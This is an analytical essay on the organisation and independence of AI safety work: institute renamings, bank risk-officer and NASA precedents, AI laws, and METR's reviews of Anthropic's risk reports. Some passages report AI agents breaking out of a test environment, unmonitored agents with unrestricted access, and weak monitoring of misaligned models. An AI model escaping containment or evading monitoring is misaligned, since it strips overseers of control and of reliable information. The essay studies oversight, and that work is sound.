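TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that Google had edited the web page of a responsible AI research team, removing "equity" and "marginalized communities" and replacing "diverse" with words such as "varied". Anthropic took down a page listing its voluntary commitments made under President Biden, which included research on bias and discrimination. After TechCrunch reported the removal, Anthropic said it still stood by the commitments and would make that clearer on its site.

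Neither edit is evidence that anyone stopped a project. Google made a more substantial change in February 2025, when it removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Reviewers could have cited that pledge against a project far more easily than the word "equity" on a team's web page.

Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, developed a scale of skin tones that Google used to make its image tools work better for people with darker skin. He told the Associated Press in April 2025 that such work was "kind of DEI-immune", because Google wants to sell its products in India and Africa. He was less sure that companies would pay for new projects like it. If he is right, a fairness project's survival depends more on its commercial value than on its name.

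### Britain's AI Security Institute

Government bodies are easier to study than companies because they announce their new names and publish their duties. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said at an AI summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Three days later, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

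The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work "won't change". Both statements could be roughly true if the institute had done little on bias, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. But its 2023 founding plan listed harmful bias among the social effects it might test for. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit.

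The institute kept its chair and gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It also continued to study some social effects. In December 2025 its researchers and their colleagues published an experiment in *Science* that tested how well chatbots change people's political opinions, using nearly 77,000 participants. That month the institute reported that a third of people in a British survey had used AI for emotional support in the past year.

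Political persuasion fits easily under "security", since a hostile government could use it. Emotional support fits less well, so the new name evidently left staff some room. It probably leaves less room for work on bias. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a chatbot gives worse legal advice to people who write in a Jamaican dialect. Under "safety", she could justify the test by saying that bad advice harms people. Now that the work is called "security" and a minister has said that bias is not the focus, she has to connect the test to crime or a foreign enemy, or propose something else.

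### The American institute's three names

The US AI Safety Institute was part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In early 2025 its staff feared layoffs. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2025) that closing the institute would "do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". The administration left the institute out of the Paris summit.

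The institute's work began to change before it was renamed. WIRED reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners new instructions, which omitted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

At the end of May, the institute was about to become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would instead be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name.

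Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Stanciuc (2026) called the renaming "more than cosmetic" in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

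The work on weapons and hacking offers good evidence for MacKenzie's view. NIST reports that the institute's task force on national security tests, set up in 2024 with experts from six departments and agencies, had members from more than 10 agencies by May 2026. That month the center agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety.

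Other parts of the remit did change. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) gave the center five areas of focus. Two were deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. The other three were spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China.

The published tests reflect that interest in China. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. More recently, NIST has reported an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it has also reported joint work with the British institute. It makes sense to test Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, but the American public mostly uses American models.

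The center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order changed the term but kept the legal definition. Trump called people who still use the old term "the enemy", though the State and Energy departments still use "AI" on some of their pages.

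This change is close to an experiment in which only the name varies, because the duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page are almost word for word those that the Commerce Department announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center is to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Neither the current list nor the 2025 one mentions bias or social effects.

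The same list makes the center responsible for guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The center therefore has to look for dangers in American models while arguing that other governments shouldn't regulate them too heavily. Facebook's policy department had a similar conflict when it both wrote rules for politicians' posts and lobbied those politicians.

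### The White House takes a closer interest

In June 2026, when the center still had its second name, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put a new executive order on AI into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which cites the Journal's article, praises the center for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. So the reports had also been useful to people who mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead.

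The center also lost two directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

In October The Information reported that three senior officials would move from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a White House official's explanation that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to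 help manage the center.

In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8 carried by ABC News, two former government officials said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the center's findings might be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped the government would rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

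Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and the head of NIST was running it as acting director. Axios had suggested in 2025 that resources would show the administration's priorities better than the name, and by that measure the center was not a high priority.

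The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. It didn't say whether the center can publish a finding that the White House dislikes.

An informal reporting line is harder to check than a formal one. If a White House official asks by phone for a milder summary, there may be no order for Congress to request. But the two sources were anonymous and no longer worked for the government, and neither described an altered finding.

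The article also overstates things a little in saying that the center has stopped publishing its research. NIST's page has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal reported the pause. In October the center, the NSA (2026) and other agencies issued advice on handling AI incidents. In November the center asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps its users, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The center does seem to have stopped publishing its most sensitive work, the results of tests on particular American models.

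### Protection or loss

A new name can protect work that has lost political support, or give managers a reason to drop whatever no longer fits. In both Britain and the United States, tests for weapons and hacking continued under the new names, but bias was dropped from the agenda. The British government said so openly. In the United States, bias disappeared from the instructions to partners and is not among the center's duties.

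It is harder to show that the names caused this. NIST changed its instructions three months before the 2025 renaming, and officials paused the center's reports three months before Trump's order on "Super Intelligence". So a center that had kept the word "safety" would probably have received the same instructions. MacKenzie's more hopeful reading has a similar weakness, because nobody knows whether the administration would have closed the institute under its old name.

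The best evidence would be a list of each body's projects six months before and six months after a renaming, noting what happened to each one. If the people who tested for bias continued their work in another department, the renaming mostly moved the work. If they left and nobody replaced them, the government gave up the work. Britain could publish such a list without revealing secrets, since it would need only each project's subject and number of staff.

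For companies, outsiders could do part of this. Google's researchers publish many papers, so anyone could count the fairness papers that the team with the edited web page published in the two years before March 2025 and in the two years after. Papers take a year or more to write, so a drop might only now be starting to show. The count would also miss studies that Google did not let its researchers publish and internal tests that were never meant for publication.

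## Industries where rules fix the reporting line

The largest American banks must have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. This rule prevents them from placing the officer under the lobbying department. Google, by contrast, needed nobody's permission to move its responsibility team to global affairs.

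Other industries have rules, some of them decades old, about who checks the work and how independent the checkers must be. Economists have compared hundreds of banks, and investigators have examined NASA's organization after two fatal accidents. Their findings can help separate the effect of a reporting line from the effects of other differences between companies, which is rarely possible with the AI cases.

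### Does the reporting line help, or do careful companies choose it?

Suppose 100 companies sell the same kind of product. Half have careful executives and a 2% chance of a serious accident each year. The other half have careless executives and a 10% chance. Who the safety staff report to doesn't affect the chance of an accident at any of them. But careful executives prefer to have safety staff report to the board, so 40 of the careful companies do this and only 10 of the careless ones do.

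A researcher who compares the companies will find an accident rate of 3.6% where safety staff report to the board and 8.4% elsewhere. Because of selection bias, the reporting line seems to prevent more than half of all accidents, even though it prevents none.

Selection can also hide the benefit of a powerful safety chief. Companies that do dangerous work have more reason to appoint one, so they may still have more accidents than other companies, just as the best heart surgeons may lose more patients because they get the hardest cases.

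Researchers can allow for differences they know about, such as a company's size. They can also follow one company over time, which removes the effect of a lasting habit of caution, but not the effect of a cautious new chief executive who promotes the safety chief and drops the riskiest products in the same year. The best evidence comes from a rule that forces some companies to change while similar companies stay the same. Studies of banks have used all these methods.

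### Risk officers at American banks

Some banks lost far more than others in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) asked whether risk officers were part of the reason. They used the filings of 72 large bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets, to score each company on an index of six facts. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

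Their main measure was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk during it. When the researchers compared each bank with itself across the years from 1995 to 2010, the difference was about 13%, enough to reduce a 4.7% fall to 4.1%.

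Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a lasting culture, but the bank's attitude to risk could still have changed. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. Other banks' decisions shouldn't reflect a bank's own attitude to risk, and the result held. But banks of similar size often have the same regulators and markets, so a shared influence could have affected them all. The researchers claim only that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result.

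The researchers found that banks that did badly in 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade and didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that selection matters a good deal, and that a powerful risk officer may be partly a sign of a bank that was already cautious. It is also hard to know which part of the index another company should copy, because the researchers tested the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, and neither had a clear link to tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time.

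The index leaves out whom the officer reports to. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines the reporting line directly, using data from 85 banks. Most of the banks were large, and their shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008.

After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, the study found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board kept about 24 cents more of each dollar of share value than banks with other arrangements. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive kept about 28 cents less. Having the risk officer among the top executives made no clear difference. By these estimates, banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met more than about six times a year. On average, committees met four times a year.

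A gap of 52 cents on the dollar is very large, but it is based on only 13 banks. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at the other six. If one of those six had lost everything instead of the average 26%, the group's average would have been 12 cents lower.

Aebi and colleagues used 2006 data on how the banks were organized, so the crisis can't have caused the reporting lines. The result also held when they allowed for each bank's performance in the 1998 crisis. But they acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could explain both the reporting line and the losses, and that they had no valid statistical tool to rule this out. Their explanation is that a chief executive who wants growth may neglect a risk officer's warnings. They add that a more independent risk officer may cost a bank some profit in normal years.

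### What happened when the law required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 came closer to an experiment. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also appoint a chief risk officer. Some banks already had both, while the rest had to change whether or not they cared about risk.

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis on data from 2005 to 2018, according to *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The new committee or officer significantly reduced risk in 3% of the versions,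 about what chance alone would produce, and increased it in 14%. The other 83% showed no clear effect.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019) reported that banks became less risky after Dodd-Frank passed. Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* concluded that the committees and officers did not cause the decline. The law's many other measures, such as regular tests of whether large banks could survive a recession, may have done more to reduce risk.

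These results conflict less with Ellul and Yerramilli than they seem to. The Dodd-Frank study measured whether a bank had a risk officer, while the earlier index also measured the officer's rank and pay. A bank that creates the post only because the law requires it can choose someone who won't challenge its decisions. There were also too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to compare those just above it with those just below. Still, the study is the best test of a legal requirement, and it gives lawmakers little reason to expect much from requiring the post alone.

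Risk officers may even have encouraged some of the trades that caused the crisis. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) describes how banks appointed them around the turn of the century and then bought far more of the new, complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. Dobbin and his colleagues suggest risk officers wanted the highest return for a given level of risk and thought derivatives offered it. Trading managers may also have watched their own behavior less closely once someone else was responsible for risk. The researchers call this "organizational licensing".

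Selection could also explain some of this, because a bank that planned to trade more derivatives had good reason to hire a risk officer first, and Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk management at banks that traded more derivatives. But licensing is still a plausible danger at an AI company, where developers might take more risk with a training run because they assume the safety team will catch any problem.

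### When a loan needs a second approval

The evidence for requiring an approval is much stronger than the evidence for any reporting line. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied about 76,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank rewarded its loan officers for lending more. Its risk managers earned a fixed salary, and people at the bank blamed them if too many borrowers defaulted. Loan officers could approve most applications themselves, but the riskiest 11% also needed a risk manager's approval.

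A computer rated each application, and Berg compared loans on either side of the rating cutoff for needing a risk manager's approval. In the later part of the period, for example, among borrowers who had borrowed 90% to 100% of their home's value, 4.36% of those with a rating of 5 defaulted. Among those with the slightly worse rating of 6, whose loans needed approval, only 2.54% did. The bank had extended the approval requirement to these and some other loans in May 2009. Defaults on the newly covered loans then dropped sharply, with no similar drop among the rest. Overall, Berg estimated that the risk managers' involvement cut defaults by more than half.

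They did this while approving about 80% of the applications they saw. If refusals alone produced the effect, the 20% they refused must have included at least 60% of the loans that would have defaulted. Some of the effect may instead have come from loan officers preparing their applications more carefully because a colleague would read them, much as product teams do when they expect a compulsory review.

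Like Meta, the bank left routine cases to software, but its rules determined which applications went to a person, while Meta leaves that choice to the product team. Loan officers could still try to avoid a review by changing the figures they had entered. Berg used their original figures to check that this hadn't produced his result.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't pursue them. Safety staff said little at the meetings where managers discussed the foam.

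After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, and NASA set one up. But that office mainly wrote policy. The people who checked the shuttle worked at the space centers. They might have to stop a launch, but their money came from the shuttle program, whose managers had to meet launch dates and control costs.

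The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had no independent safety program and lacked checks and balances, PBS (2003) reported. The board recommended a new technical authority to set the shuttle's technical requirements and rule on every request to depart from them. The authority would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule and program cost", according to Spaceflight Now. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in an article by Graham Warwick. The board also recommended giving the safety office at headquarters its own funding and direct authority over everyone who worked on shuttle safety.

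The Columbia Accident Investigation Board didn't trust NASA to stay careful by itself. The board wrote in *A Look Ahead* (2003) that the memory of the accident would make everyone vigilant for a while, but "that energy will inevitably dissipate over time". It wanted NASA to report to Congress every year on the new arrangements. It also thought the culture would not change without pressure from the top, because people had grown used to keeping problems within their own center or program.

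NASA set up an engineering and safety center funded by headquarters. In 2005 it gave selected engineers the authority to rule on technical standards without answering to the shuttle program. Under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it soon moved much of that authority to the engineering departments of the space centers. An outside task group judged in 2005 that NASA had met 12 of the board's 15 conditions for flying again, including the one on independent authority, which required only a detailed plan.

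In June 2006, NASA had to decide whether to launch the shuttle Discovery. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against the launch because foam could still come off the tank. Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could wait at the space station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle, and Discovery returned safely. The new independence made a difference, since both officials had objected on the record and Griffin had to answer for overruling them, but it did not give them a veto.

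The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence for the reforms. The program had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 67% chance of completing 22 more safely. In July 2025, current and former NASA employees objected in the Voyager Declaration to changes to technical authority for reasons other than safety. They evidently thought the arrangement was worth defending and NASA's leaders might weaken it.

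### Drug factories and corporate compliance

US drug rules have long required manufacturers to have a quality control unit that can approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. If a batch of blood-pressure tablets contains too little of the active ingredient, the unit can reject it even if the production manager objects. The manufacturer must also give the unit adequate laboratories, but the basic rule sets no minimum budget and doesn't specify which executive the unit must report to. European rules are stricter about independence. They require the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other, and an expert called the Qualified Person must certify each batch before sale.

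Companies don't always use quality units as the rules intend. One of the faults American inspectors have recorded most often is a quality unit that had no written procedures or didn't fully follow them. This is a clear case of decoupling, and the public knows about it because inspectors visit the factories and read the records.

The US Justice Department doesn't prescribe where a company's compliance staff should report, but it gives companies a reason to consider the question. Prosecutors weigh the quality of a company's compliance program when they decide whether to charge the company with a crime and what penalty to seek. Under guidance that the department updated in September 2024, they ask where the compliance staff sit, whether they have direct access to the board, and whether the company has refused them resources. They also compare what the company spends on finding business with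 what it spends on detecting risks.

Prosecutors may also ask whether compliance staff have ever stopped or changed a deal. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish similar information about launches that were challenged. A company may never have to answer the prosecutors' questions, but its lawyers know them in advance and can use them to argue for a bigger compliance budget.

### What AI rules require

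The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to prescribing an organization chart. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risks", which are much the same dangers that catastrophic-risk teams work on.

Companies that follow the code divide up responsibility for these risks, and the code describes one acceptable division. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees the work. Executives such as the head of research manage the risks that their own departments create. At least one other executive, who must not run research or product development, supports and monitors that work.

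Under this arrangement, OpenAI's research chief could manage the risks of a new model, but an executive outside research and product would have to monitor them. Google's global affairs department could do the monitoring, because it doesn't build models. The code therefore addresses the conflict between safety and launches, but not the one between safety and lobbying, which caused trouble at Facebook in India.

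Companies that sign the code also promise to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a promise could have helped the Superalignment team when managers turned down its requests for chips. But the code sets no amounts, so a company and its safety staff can still disagree about what is enough. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the AI Act.

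American state AI laws mostly regulate what companies publish and report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, including their internal governance practices. Under this law, a company can have its safety staff report to a scientist, a lawyer or a lobbyist, as long as it describes its practices truthfully and follows them.

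SB 53 creates a way around the usual reporting line. Large developers must give staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous channel for reporting certain dangers. The company must tell the person each month what it is doing about the report, and must inform its officers and directors of such reports at least every quarter. A tester whose manager ignores a warning about bioweapons can therefore reach the board without the manager's help. An ethics researcher who finds that a hiring tool discriminates against women probably can't use this route, because the law is about catastrophic risks.

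New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires companies to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. That regulator already requires many banks and insurers to have a chief information security officer who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. The RAISE Act does not require AI companies to have a similar officer for catastrophic risk.

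Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits need not change whom safety staff report to. But auditors will want evidence that the company did what it promised, so safety staff will have a good reason to keep written records even if the company's lawyers would prefer to discuss things by phone.

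### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

The European bank's loan officers were in much the same position as product managers with a launch date. Both gain from saying yes, and somebody else deals with most of the consequences. Berg's result suggests that requiring approval from someone with different incentives could work at an AI company, at least for ordinary faults. A company with as many reviews as Meta could test this by sending every product change above a certain risk score to a human reviewer, then comparing complaints and emergency fixes for changes just above and just below that score.

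This method wouldn't work for catastrophic risks. The bank knew within two years which borrowers had defaulted, and it had thousands of loans to learn from. An AI company facing severe dangers is more like NASA, for which even 22 safe flights showed little about the risk.

Drug makers also have the advantage of written specifications. A chemist in the quality unit who rejects a batch of tablets can point to a number in the specification. Few such numbers exist for AI models. A tester who thinks a chatbot encourages delusions has to argue for a limit on how often that is acceptable, and a product manager can dispute it. OpenAI tried to set a specification with its threshold for hacking abilities, but the company can change it alone, while a drug maker needs regulators' approval for major changes to its specifications.

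Drug rules suit AI better than a simple release gate in one respect, because a drug maker's quality unit can reject ingredients and half-finished products as well as the final tablets. An equivalent unit at an AI company would have to approve training data and large training runs, and could have asked for better isolation before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. Its staff would have to work near the developers to understand the training, even if someone other than the developers decided their pay and promotions.

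The bank studies also assume a board that can stand up to the chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholders' votes. A risk officer reporting to that board could warn the directors honestly, but they would have little power to act if Zuckerberg disagreed. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, but he returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

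## Do these teams exist mainly to make the company look responsible?

U.S. law requires large banks to employ a chief risk officer, but few laws require AI companies to employ ethicists or people who test for catastrophic risks. Most of the large developers have done so anyway. Critics say they do it mainly for legitimacy cover, meaning that a visible team helps a company win trust or avoid regulation without changing its decisions. They call the practice ethics washing, or safetywashing when it concerns severe dangers.

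### Where the argument comes from

The idea that organizations create departments to look responsible is older than AI safety teams. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that many organizations have departments and procedures that hardly affect their work because the public, the courts and the government expect them, and an organization without them looks negligent. The usual explanation had been that formal structure makes work more efficient. Safety departments were one of their examples. A company needs no-smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the rule.

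Such expectations often conflict with getting the work done, so organizations keep the two apart, hence the term "decoupling". Managers don't inspect the work closely, and everyone assumes in good faith that the professionals are doing it properly. This doesn't require anyone to lie, since an executive can set up an ethics team, sincerely believe in it, and never ask whether it changed a product.

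Meyer and Rowan expected this to happen most where results are hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to prove that a high school graduate learned nothing. A chatbot's safety is also hard to judge, because the chatbot can do well in a demonstration and still give a lonely user terrible advice months later.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied similar ideas to American civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work but contained little detail about what employers had to do. She showed in 1992 that many employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which signaled that they were complying. In later work, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such offices as evidence of compliance, often without asking how well they worked, so employers had helped to define what the law required of them.

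In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished between a company that ignores its own policy and one that follows the policy without achieving its purpose. According to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, they thought that demands for transparency had made it riskier to ignore a policy, so companies now more often follow policies that don't work. This is especially likely when results are hard to measure and staff champion an outside cause, as is the case in AI ethics. The legal scholar Ari Waldman found something similar in privacy departments. According to Ahlawat and colleagues' summary of his work, these departments produced extensive documentation but gave consumers weak protection.

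Critics of AI companies began to make the same charge in the late 2010s. Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that companies were promoting voluntary ethics as an alternative to law. He wanted their commitments to have independent outside oversight and to state clearly how they related to existing legal duties. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, went further in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). He described three possibilities for regulation: none, moderate rules that require technical adjustments, and strict rules that limit or ban some uses. In his account, the industry promoted talk of ethics to avoid the strict rules.

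Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd were less inclined to blame a deliberate strategy. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), they interviewed people responsible for ethics at technology companies. They thought the work suffered because these people shared certain beliefs with their colleagues, including that technical problems have technical solutions and that the market decides what is possible. A team could therefore end up serving mainly to make the company look responsible, even if neither its members nor its executives wanted that.

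The term "safetywashing" came into use around 2022, when Adam Scholl warned on the forum LessWrong that companies might present ordinary AI development as safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, tested a version of this concern by comparing models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. More capable models scored higher on many of the tests. A company could therefore announce progress on safety after building a more capable model, even if its safety team had done nothing.

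### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A visible safety or ethics team earns a company trust.
2. That trust doesn't depend on whether the team changes decisions.
3. Outsiders can't see whether the team changes decisions.
4. Giving the team real authority is costly.

The conclusion that companies will favor visible teams without power doesn't quite follow, because a team with authority can also save a company money by preventing accidents, and outsiders may eventually find out that a team is powerless.

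Suppose a visible team brings a company $20 million a year through sales, recruits and gentler treatment by regulators, and costs $5 million in salaries, so it is worth $15 million a year. Giving the team the power to stop launches would cost the company another $15 million in delays but save it $6 million in accidents, reducing the team's value to $6 million. If exposure of a powerless team as a sham would cost the company $30 million, a 10% yearly chance of exposure lowers that team's value to $12 million. Once the chance exceeds 30%, the company does better to give the team real power.

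These figures are invented, but the argument depends on amounts like these. A company has a motive to use a team as cover if trust is valuable, giving the team authority costs more than it saves, and the company is unlikely to be found out.

### Whose trust the company needs

Visible teams may not earn much trust. Polls found that trust in the technology sector was falling while companies were setting these teams up, and critics soon accused the companies of ethics washing.

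But a company doesn't have to convince the general public. A hospital choosing a supplier may ask only whether the company has a responsible AI team. A legislator may feel reassured after meeting the head of safety, and a researcher with two job offers may choose the company with like-minded colleagues. In Meyer and Rowan's theory, too, a safety department mainly protects a company from looking negligent. Visible teams do seem to earn this limited kind of trust.

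OpenAI received credit for promising its Superalignment team computing power while managers were turning down the team's requests. The company's reputation suffered when Jan Leike resigned and complained about the team's treatment. This seems to contradict the claim that trust doesn't depend on what a team achieves, but outsiders' trust depended on the team's treatment only once they knew about it. The argument therefore depends heavily on what outsiders can see.

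### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, is a good test of how much an outsider can see. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR had seen some private material and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that claim.

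In August, Anthropic published a new risk report judging that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. In October, three METR staff members wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) that this was probably right. But their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

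The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted Anthropic's safeguards too much, as we would expect if the cover argument were right, but the public learned this because METR published the reviewers' view.

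Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. However, they described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could spot a weak argument in the report but not a problem that Anthropic's staff had left out.

By then Anthropic had begun to give another METR team much more access. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It would instead let evaluators publish their conclusions after seeing what its own employees see.

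Two results of closer access came out on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) brought the finding to a wide audience. It reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

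This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of it.

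Gyges (2026) answered the question in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. He pointed to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. If he is right, Anthropic now has a second visible team without power, this one outside the company.

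METR's published criticism is good evidence against that reading, because a company that only wanted reassurance would hardly want a reviewer who calls its report inadequate. Anthropic's August report also included facts that were hardly reassuring. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, these included an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and direct training on misaligned behavior during a production run. But Gyges's point about revocable access still holds, because a reviewer who depends on the company's permission may find it easier to publish a mixed verdict than a devastating one.

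METR's review was thorough, but it judged how dangerous Anthropic's models were and how well the company supported its claims, which is slightly different from judging whether the safety team exists mainly for cover. A company can get a favorable verdict because its models are too weak to do much harm, even if its safety team has no influence. To test that influence, an evaluator would have to compare the staff's objections with what the company did next. METR's new access might make that possible, since Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that companies follow their own safety practices.

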